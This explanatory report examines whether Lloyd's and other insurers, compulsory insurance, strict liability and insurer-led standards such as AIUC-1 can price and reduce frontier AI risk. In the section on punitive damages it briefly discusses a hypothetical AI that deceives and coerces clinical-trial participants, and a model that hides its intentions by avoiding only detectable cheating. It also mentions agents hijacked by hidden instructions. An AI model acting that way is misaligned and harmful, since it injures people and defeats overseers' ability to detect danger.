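# Can insurance markets such as Lloyd's of London price and reduce frontier AI risk?

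## How Lloyd's and other insurers price risk and cover AI today

In an insurance contract, one party pays a fixed premium and the other agrees to cover certain losses. Liability insurance, the kind that matters most for AI, pays what a policyholder legally owes to people it has harmed. Some legal scholars and companies want liability insurers to act as private regulators of frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would have to buy cover for the harm they might cause, and insurers, with their own money at stake, would charge careless developers more. For this to work, insurers must be able to price the risk, and their prices and conditions must make developers safer. Accurate pricing alone may not be enough, because a reckless developer could pay a high premium and stay reckless.

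### The Lloyd's market

Lloyd's of London comes up often in this debate because it specialises in risks that ordinary insurers find too large or too unusual. It is a marketplace, not an insurance company. Investors fund syndicates, which take on the risks. Firms called managing agents run the syndicates and employ the underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price. A syndicate can also let an outside firm, called a coverholder, write policies on its behalf, so a small startup can sell a policy backed by a Lloyd's syndicate. The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market and sets its rules. Each syndicate's underwriters decide separately whether to insure a given AI company, so one syndicate might take a tenth of the risk while others decline.

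Lloyd's is a large market, with gross written premium of £34.7 billion in the first half of 2026, up from £32.5 billion a year earlier (Lloyd's, 2026). Its combined ratio was 90.8%, meaning that claims and expenses used up about 91 pence of each pound of premium, which left an underwriting profit of £1.9 billion. Investment returns helped bring profit before tax to £3.5 billion. Lloyd's' *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) puts the market's total capital at £48.4 billion, or about $65 billion at the exchange rate used by the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). That capital has to cover losses from hurricanes, ships and everything else the market insures. Carrier Management also reported that prices across the market fell by 6.7%. Insurers that are cutting prices to win customers are probably in a weak position to demand expensive precautions from them.

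### How insurers build a premium

An insurer starts a premium with the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. It then adds its expenses, such as staff and brokers' commissions, and a charge for uncertainty. This charge pays investors for keeping money ready in case claims are unusually high, and protects the insurer if its estimate of the expected loss is wrong. The charge is modest in car insurance, where insurers have records of millions of accidents, but it can be most of the price for a new technology.

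Suppose an insurer writes 100 policies, each with a limit (the most the policy will pay) of $10 million and a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The insurer expects to pay 100 × 1% × $10 million, or $10 million a year, which is $100,000 per policy.

If the losses are independent, bad years are rare. The insurer would pay more than $50 million only if there were at least six full losses in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,900. Suppose instead that all 100 policyholders depend on the same AI model, and that only a fault in that model can cause a loss. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it pays $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million, so an insurer who looked only at the average would charge the same premium for both books of business.

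The charge for uncertainty is much higher for the linked policies. They carry what insurers call correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause. If the insurer keeps $50 million in reserve for the independent policies and $1 billion for the linked ones, and investors want 10% a year on that money, the return spread over 100 policies costs $50,000 per independent policy and $1 million per linked policy. With the expected loss of $100,000 added, the same $10 million of cover costs about $150,000 before expenses if the policies are independent and about $1.1 million if they are linked. Few companies would pay $1.1 million to remove an expected loss of $100,000.

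Insurance also weakens the policyholder's incentive to take care, because someone else pays for the loss. This is called moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving the policyholder to pay the first part of any claim, by inspecting, and by making cover conditional on precautions. All of this requires the insurer to tell a careful customer from a careless one.

Insurers have turned these worries into criteria for what they can insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six, condensed from a list that Berliner drew up in 1982. The loss should be accidental. Insurers should be able to estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. Losses should be independent of one another, and the worst possible loss should have a ceiling. Both sides should find the premium acceptable. The policyholder should not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless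 because of the cover.

AI does badly on these criteria, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, which used a longer list of nine criteria. Generative AI failed three outright (maximum possible loss, loss frequency, and information asymmetry) and strained most of the others. CSIS treats information asymmetry as the most basic failure. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls customers describe exist.

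"Fails" is a bit strong, though, because an insurer can always cap its loss on a policy by selling a small limit. A $25 million policy costs it at most $25 million plus legal fees, whatever the AI does. But small limits don't stop one failure from triggering many policies at once, and a thousand such policies that depend on the same model have combined limits of $25 billion.

### Silent coverage, exclusions and new AI products

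Most of the AI cover in force today is "silent coverage": insurers wrote their standard business policies before generative AI became common, and those policies neither mention nor exclude it. If a law firm files a brief full of citations that a chatbot invented, the client's claim looks like ordinary professional negligence, and the firm would turn to its professional indemnity policy. In 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake of a chief financial officer on a video call to get about $25 million from an employee in Hong Kong, as Ross (2026) recounts for S&P Global. A company defrauded this way might claim on its crime insurance. In both cases, the insurer may have charged nothing for the AI risk. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the insurance startup Testudo, told Ross that insurers are "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". He has a commercial interest in that view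 because he sells explicit AI cover, but CSIS also reports general agreement that current blanket policies cover AI.

Insurers have started to close the gap, as they did earlier with cyberattacks. In the United States, they have mostly done so by excluding AI. Ross lists American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the large insurers that asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has an exclusion for general liability policies that excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April 2026 report in *The Information* that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

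That approval rate doesn't measure how many policies now contain an exclusion, because insurers may choose not to use one that has been approved. It also leaves out surplus lines insurers, which don't need state approval for their wording. Lloyd's syndicates write much of their American business on that basis. Still, exclusions seem to be becoming more common. CSIS thinks they could become the norm at the next round of renewals, and by November Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, was warning insurance brokers that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, mostly without their clients checking.

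Nobody yet knows how far the exclusions reach. AI now drafts marketing copy and screens job applicants, as Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?*. If a company rejects an applicant after software has ranked the candidates, it is unclear whether a discrimination claim would arise out of AI. Lyons expects disputes over coverage. Instead of excluding AI, some British insurers are replacing implied cover with explicit AI wording across major commercial lines, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

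Affirmative coverage explicitly names AI losses and promises to pay for them, and a small market for it has grown up partly around Lloyd's. Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance that works with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, launched a Lloyd's-backed product in April 2025. Leung and colleagues describe its focus as hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) and wider AI liability. Testudo, which completed a ten-week startup programme at Lloyd's, covers companies whose generative AI causes harm. Lewin-Smith told Ross that Testudo can quote a price within an hour based on who supplies the underlying model, what the customer uses it for, and what business the customer is in. Testudo also scans American lawsuits to see where claims are coming from. This is a sensible way to price the kinds of claims people already bring, but it is little help in pricing kinds of harm that have never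 reached a court.

Other insurers cover other AI risks. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from a model's training data. Coalition covers the cost of responding to deepfakes, and Apollo covers autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs several leading advocates of insurance as regulation, also sells AI policies. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters now ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI before agreeing to cover them. This is about as close as the current market comes to the regulatory role that advocates want insurers to play. But CSIS reports that these specialty products cover at most $25–50 million per customer.

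Leung and colleagues tried to map all this. They took 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions, and three people coded each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They then sorted the threats into four tiers:

- perils that some insurer affirmatively covers, such as hallucination and model drift
- perils that older policies may cover silently
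- perils that insurers are actively excluding
- perils outside conventional private insurance

The last tier is a mix of risks, including systems that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which leaves them open to hijacking by hidden instructions. Leung and colleagues think such systems need better controls before anyone insures them. The tier also includes AI-washing, where a company makes false claims about its AI, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongdoing of any kind. The only new problem they find in this tier is foundation model concentration, in which thousands of companies build on a few models and one failure upstream hits them all, as in the 100-policy example with one shared cause. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price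 a model provider's mistake that spreads to many.

The map is seriously limited because it is based on public statements rather than policy wordings. If an insurer's website names hallucination, the threat counts as covered, even though the contract's conditions might remove most of that cover. The map presents its count of affirmative cover as an upper bound, and it seems right to read it as a map of what insurers advertise.

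Underwriters at Lloyd's seem only moderately concerned about AI, though they expect their exposures to grow. *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), published by the Lloyd's Market Association in January, covers 144 responses from managing agents, 94% of them from underwriters. Respondents judged how plausible four scenarios were and how much they might cost. They rated the potential impact highest for professional indemnity, where bad advice from an AI tool causes a client's loss. They found it plausible that an AI malfunction could take down computer systems, but expected their customers' risk management to reduce the impact. They also found a self-driving vehicle accident plausible but did not agree on how severe the losses might be, and they thought an AI-related product recall highly unlikely for now.

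The association gathered these opinions in mid-2025, which is a long time ago given how fast AI changes. Every scenario concerned a company that uses AI, and none covered a catastrophe that starts with a developer, so the lack of alarm is weak evidence about frontier risk.

The Corporation has sounded less relaxed. In a message to the market in May 2026, its performance chief, Rachel Turk, rated the adequacy of cyber insurance prices as "Marginal" and weakening rapidly (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*). AI made this worse because attackers were using it and it raised new questions about what cyber policies cover. Turk also noted that the market has no historical data on cyber catastrophes, so assumptions about them are "widely open to interpretation". If that is true of cyber insurance, which has existed since the 1990s, it must be at least as true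 of AI.

### What frontier developers hold

Almost everything above concerns companies that use AI, such as the law firm with the chatbot and the employer with the screening software. Their losses are mostly familiar ones with a new cause. A company that trains a frontier model is in a different position, because thousands of other businesses rely on its product and the worst harms people fear from it have no precedent. The available information about developers' own cover comes from press reports and one stock market filing.

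In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with Aon as its broker. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to Carrier Management (2025), and all the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and had discussed forming a captive (an insurance company owned by the firm it insures), according to the same reporting as quoted in Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A captive funded by OpenAI would leave the risk with OpenAI and remove the outside insurer whose scrutiny is the point of the regulatory proposals.

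Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated. CSIS says the money is coming from the company's own balance sheet, while Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, says only that insurance did not fully pay for it. This one copyright case, which involved no physical injury, cost five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

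The filing that Sellers describes is the registration statement that Anthropic published on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports for *Fortune* in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also states that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This warning fits the reported numbers, although such warnings are easy to write and companies include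 many of them so that shareholders can't later sue over an omission.

Sellers notes that Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, promising to pay certain losses for others with no upper limit. AI vendors evidently take back some of the risk this way, which complicates a claim by CSIS that they cap their liability and so leave the remaining risk with their customers.

A developer as rich as Anthropic may not want much insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand, about twice the total capital of the Lloyd's market, but also roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A $50 million policy is tiny compared with these sums, so the threat of losing it would not lead the company to delay a model.

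Ordinary policies also exclude some kinds of catastrophe, whether or not AI is involved. Liability insurers commonly exclude war, nuclear accidents and harm that the policyholder intended, and many have excluded communicable disease since the COVID-19 pandemic. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The dangers in Anthropic's filing include hostile use of its models and help with dangerous weapons. If an attacker used a model to make a pathogen, or a government used one to shut down a rival's power grid, many policies would exclude the loss even without an AI exclusion.

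## The case for strict liability with compulsory insurance

Frontier developers carry little insurance partly because they don't expect to pay for much of the harm they might cause. Law professor Gabriel Weil wants to change that in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). If a company's model helps terrorists build a bioweapon, the victims bear most of the loss, so the company will take more risk than society wants. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates it pay.

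Governments can tax an activity for the harm it causes when they can measure that harm, as they roughly can for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can measure how much danger one training decision adds. But when an AI system hurts someone, investigators can often trace the harm to a particular developer. Weil therefore concludes that liability lawsuits are better suited to AI than a tax.

### What negligence law misses

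People harmed by AI can already sue under tort law, usually for negligence, but they have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this with a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether OpenAI ran the standard safety tests before releasing a model, not whether it should have released the model at all. If OpenAI ran the tests and a criminal got round the safeguards anyway, the victims would probably lose, even if OpenAI's engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

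Weil's first remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend this category to the training and deployment of powerful models that nobody fully understands.

Courts may refuse to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to frontier AI. They are slow to add activities to that category, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), and they usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. That could protect a company that lets anyone download its model more than one that runs the model on its own servers.

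Even strict liability doesn't fully deter a company from causing losses larger than it can pay. Suppose a developer could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. A $200 billion disaster and a $10 trillion disaster would then cost its shareholders the same, so they have no financial reason to spend more to prevent the larger one. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Losses on this scale have happened. An article on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

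Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage as their models gained dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it could buy an affordable policy or raise enough money from investors to self-insure. Developers would pay for the risk at deployment instead of years later in court, and an underwriter who didn't share their optimism would have a say in the decision. This is close to a licensing system with an underwriter in place of the regulator, and Weil accepts that it is "a bit of a hybrid".

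### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurance coverage is also limited. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest available policies at around $10 billion. For bigger risks, he proposes punitive damages, which a court can add to the victim's compensation. A court would award them after a near miss, an accident that the developer can afford to pay for but that could easily have been a catastrophe.

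Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million, but no court could collect most of the damages. Suppose the release also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near miss. If courts add $10 billion to the damages after a near miss, the expected cost of that addition to the developer is also $10 million, so the developer has to take the catastrophe into account before it happens.

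The rarer near misses are, the larger the award has to be. If the chance of one were 1 in 100,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion, again more than the developer could pay. Weil's rule of thumb is that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten.

Weil's own example is simpler and a bit too lenient. An AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion, so it awards each victim an extra $20 million. But the developer pays that $2 billion only if a near miss like this trial happens. If the chance of that was one in ten, the developer's expected payment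 was $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

For the scheme to work, the precautions that prevent near misses must also reduce the larger risk, and Weil would increase the award where the two are more closely linked. Otherwise developers might suppress only the near misses. After the clinical trial case, for example, a company might train its model to avoid only the kinds of cheating that investigators catch. If the model then behaved well until it had a chance to do something worse, the larger risk would remain, without the near misses that warn of it. Weil acknowledges this problem and the possibility that near misses will be rare, but sees no strong reason to expect either. That seems too relaxed, since models that hide their intentions are one of the main risks the scheme is meant to reduce.

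American law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in the clinical trial example is 200 times compensatory damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but neither can overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

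Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, because the wrongdoer is supposed to bear the punishment. An insurer there would not owe the $10 billion, so it would have no reason to charge for the risk. Weil's two remedies would then reinforce each other only if legislatures made an exception.

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds the practical objection that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. On this view, juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't consistently estimate too high or too low. This is reasonable if there are enough trials for the errors to average out, but there might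 be only a handful.

### The nuclear model

Trout is the other leading advocate of compulsory insurance and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from such a requirement. Before taking that job, Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that lawmakers should treat frontier developers as they treat nuclear power companies. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not, say, the businesses using its model. Insurers would then know which policy had to pay and wouldn't have to reserve money for the same disaster under several companies' policies.

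Liability would also be capped to keep premiums affordable. The cap favors developers less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. Trout argues that a cap well above what they could pay, with insurance up to the cap, would improve on the limit set by bankruptcy. Trout expects that raising the cap beyond roughly $200 billion would make developers do less, but not make them more careful. The paper gives no data for that figure.

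Weil thinks the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up the American nuclear scheme, makes sense as a way to compensate victims, but rejects a similar liability cap for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

Nuclear insurers help monitor the safety of the plants they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells liability cover to power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires them to join the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the federal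 regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the regulator had the power to shut the plant down, so it's hard to say how much credit insurance deserves.

### Two kinds of mandate

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that a badly written insurance requirement could achieve almost nothing. The article measures insurance by its net regulatory effect, which is the harm that insurers prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds. Nonprofit groups, not Trout's employer, funded the article.

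The form of compulsory insurance that Trout considers bad is broad and shallow. Many AI developers and users would have to insure against all sorts of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives.

The better version of compulsory insurance would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy cover, and only for catastrophic risks that the law names. They would need limits of at least about $2 billion, from an insurer with a high financial rating. Policies couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological and nuclear weapons. Cover from a captive, an insurer the developer owns, wouldn't meet the requirement.

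Today's insurers wouldn't sell this policy. Trout estimates from conversations with them that a few might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million.

That failure is part of the plan, because it would force someone to create a specialised insurer. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return its surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If they didn't, the government would threaten to make insurers share the risk through a compulsory pool, called a joint underwriting association. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and invest less in prevention. Either would probably be a monopoly, which Trout sees as an advantage because competitors couldn't copy its safety research and undercut it.

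A monopoly insurer works better under strict liability than under negligence. Courts judge negligence largely by what the rest of the industry does, so a sole insurer could reduce claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive, but if the insurer is a mutual, the competing AI companies would own the organization that inspects them. Each company would want the mutual to restrain its rivals, but all of them would also want cheap coverage.

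Trout puts the most coverage one company could get at about $20 billion. This estimate is based on established kinds of insurance, where the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions and some companies hold several. It doesn't conflict with the $500 million figure, because it is for what insurers might cover once they understood AI as well as they understand aircraft.

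### Can the companies pay?

Trout used to think, as Weil does, that the main problem was judgment-proofness (developers being unable to pay the damages they owe), and was surprised to change position in 2025. The big technology groups could easily pay $20 billion. Trout thought the startups probably couldn't, although Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money. At the time, Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion.

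Those figures are badly out of date. With the $131 billion in its share filing, Anthropic could probably pay a $20 billion award. But it couldn't pay much more than 1% of a $10 trillion loss, even with insurance.

Trout's other reason is psychological. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. In Trout's view, the bigger problems are the race for market share, safety research that helps competitors as much as the company paying for it, and overconfident founders. An AI disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and no single company would bear all of that harm. As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher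 priority.

This is persuasive, but it also undermines the case for relying on premiums. At a premium of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year, about 0.15% of what Anthropic has on hand. If keeping $80 billion in reserve wouldn't change how a chief executive behaves, a $200 million premium probably won't either. Most of the safety benefit would have to come from the insurer's power to stop a deployment by refusing cover. The insurer might be reluctant to use that power, particularly if it were a mutual part-owned by the developer. Trout calls a complete halt to AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory".

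### Losses above the ceiling

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, suggests several other sources of money for losses too large for ordinary insurance, including catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds put up the full sum in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but they are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. They would improve developers' incentives only if their price tracked each developer's precautions, and investors know far less about those precautions than the developers do.

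The report also considers a layered federal backstop like the one for nuclear power. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. The shared middle layer gives operators a reason to police each other, but the top layer weakens their incentive to prevent accidents because taxpayers bear the largest losses. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme set up after September 11, which they call a straight subsidy, made policyholders less careful. But governments can't credibly promise not to help after a disaster, so developers already have, in effect, a free backstop. A formal one would at least let the government charge developers and demand security measures in return.

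Another way to fill the middle layer, proposed in the article on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, is to make all frontier companies jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay. This would give them a reason to watch each other. But there are only a handful of them, so together they could pay perhaps a few times what the richest could pay alone.

In 2024 Trout proposed that the government insure developers directly and require them to pay a risk-based fee each time they train a model above a certain size. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of various disasters. It would pay respondents more when their answers were more common than other respondents had predicted, which is meant to make honesty the most profitable strategy. The fees would help fund safety research.

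For extinction this amounts to a tax, since nobody would be left to collect the insurance. That is acceptable if the aim is deterrence. But Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't lower them by being careful. Trout's own fee would depend heavily on computing power and is open to much the same complaint, unless the survey also rewarded each developer's precautions.

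### Should tort law only fill gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should play a smaller part, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards. Victims may never learn that an AI system was involved in their loss, cases take years, and it is hard to sue over damage to an election. The threat of a lawsuit also least deters the developers who most underestimate their own risks. Compulsory insurance might help with that last problem, but van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could cover unprecedented catastrophes of unknown size.

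Weil replies that regulation is good at enforcing known precautions, but nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for better ones. Legislatures could set the liability rules in advance, so developers wouldn't have to wait for the courts. This is a good argument against relying on fixed rules. But Weil also accepts that liability fails where near misses are rare, and suggests that regulators might then have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

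Liability may also discourage developers from finding out what their models can do, because a safety report can become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore calls liability without regulation "in certain respects perverse". Strict liability would reduce this problem because victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness. Weil's punitive damages could revive it, because the award depends on how much risk the developer should have foreseen. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the basis of the law, but let victims reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

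Mark Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make the public pay twice to insure the same injuries. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If an AI company's insurer must also cover their injuries, people pay once through their own premiums and again through higher prices. They could end up worse off even if strict liability made AI somewhat safer. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, but a weaker one to Trout's narrow mandate, which covers only rare disasters and is mainly meant to prevent them.

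### The law so far

California has come closest to adopting some of these ideas, but it settled on a milder law. The bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Anthropic told lawmakers it preferred to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes in cases where their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough and that nobody can sue after an extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't make them strictly liable or require them to buy insurance.

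Compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers still seems to be a proposal, and Trout and colleagues described their July 2026 plans for covering such losses as preliminary. American courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort suits about general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan cites several against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court ruled on motions to dismiss in 2025, a stage well before any award of damages. State and federal lawmakers have mostly focused on similar harms, such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. These harms are terrible, but a large developer can pay damages for them without insurance.

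## The case for standards and audits led by insurers

Some advocates of compulsory insurance also favour an approach that wouldn't need a new law. Many large companies hesitate to buy AI products that might leak their data or mislead their customers. If they buy only from insured vendors, and insurers cover only vendors that have certain safeguards, then vendors must add those safeguards to sell to these companies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that smaller AI vendors already buy insurance for this reason. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Trout was a consultant to it at the time.

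On this view, an insurer has the right incentives to write safety rules. It wants fewer accidents because it pays for them, but it doesn't want rules so strict that companies won't use AI, because then it couldn't sell them policies. Trout and colleagues explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a written standard also makes the insurer's work easier. The insurer can compare applicants against the same list, rely on an auditor's report instead of a long questionnaire, and contest a claim if the policyholder let its certification lapse.

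The best evidence that customers can drive this comes from copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over what its Copilot tools produced, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. But those customers wanted protection from being sued themselves. A bank choosing a chatbot has the same reason to care whether the chatbot invents a refund policy, but much less reason to care whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

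### Underwriters Laboratories and other precedents

Advocates' favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories. In the late nineteenth century, electrical equipment brought new fire hazards, and property insurers had to pay for the damage. In 1894 they founded a laboratory that wrote standards for electrical and fire safety equipment, tested products such as sprinklers, and certified those that passed. This history comes from a report by Trout and colleagues that AIUC led.

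At first, no law required manufacturers to get the Underwriters Laboratories mark, but insurers treated it as a sign that a risk was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for it too. The electrical codes of the United States, Canada and Mexico now require sprinklers and building materials to be certified by an approved body such as Underwriters Laboratories. The National Fire Protection Association, another nonprofit that insurers formed, drafted those codes.

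Trout and colleagues give the example of the arc-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. Underwriters Laboratories investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Residential fires involving an electrical failure fell 27%, from about 63,000 in 1996 to 46,000 in 2019. The decline is weak evidence for regulation by insurers, because much else changed in American homes over those 23 years and the code, not insurers, made the device compulsory.

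The other two precedents have similar problems. Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, which later rated cars for crash safety and lobbied for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit it with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the institute existed for less than half of that century, and the federal government began regulating car safety within about ten years of its founding.

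Fire insurers also had a stronger reason to act than AI liability insurers do. A property insurer pays when a house burns down, usually without anyone having to prove the wiring's maker was at fault. A liability insurer can save money by helping its customers win lawsuits as well as by preventing harm. If courts would never hold AI vendors liable for some kind of harm, the vendors' insurers have no financial reason to write a standard to prevent it.

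AI is also much harder to test than an appliance. A laboratory can test a few toasters from a production line and expect the next million to behave the same way. If the wiring overheats, engineers can reproduce the fault on a bench. One AI model can answer customers' questions, write code and move money, and it might refuse a bad request a hundred times and then comply when someone rewords it. The vendor may also replace the model within months. Trout and colleagues accept that the analogy is imperfect, mainly because AI products change so fast, and conclude that AI standards need much more frequent updates. Frequent updates would help standards keep up, but no test would cover everything a general-purpose model might do.

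### How AIUC certifies an agent

*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million, in a round led by the investment firm NFDG. The Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann also invested. Kvist, the chief executive, had been Anthropic's first product hire. Dattani had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The third founder, Brandon Wang, had started a consumer underwriting business. Kvist predicted that the market for insuring AI agents would reach $500 billion by 2030, more than five times the annual premiums of the whole Lloyd's market at its 2026 pace.

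An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails or issuing refunds, with little human supervision. A vendor that wants insurance through AIUC must first have its agent certified against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Insurers use the results to decide whether to offer cover. AIUC works with established insurers. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast with Dattani, describes insurance through Lloyd's of London. Kvist told Goldman that agents that pass could get better terms, as cars with airbags do.

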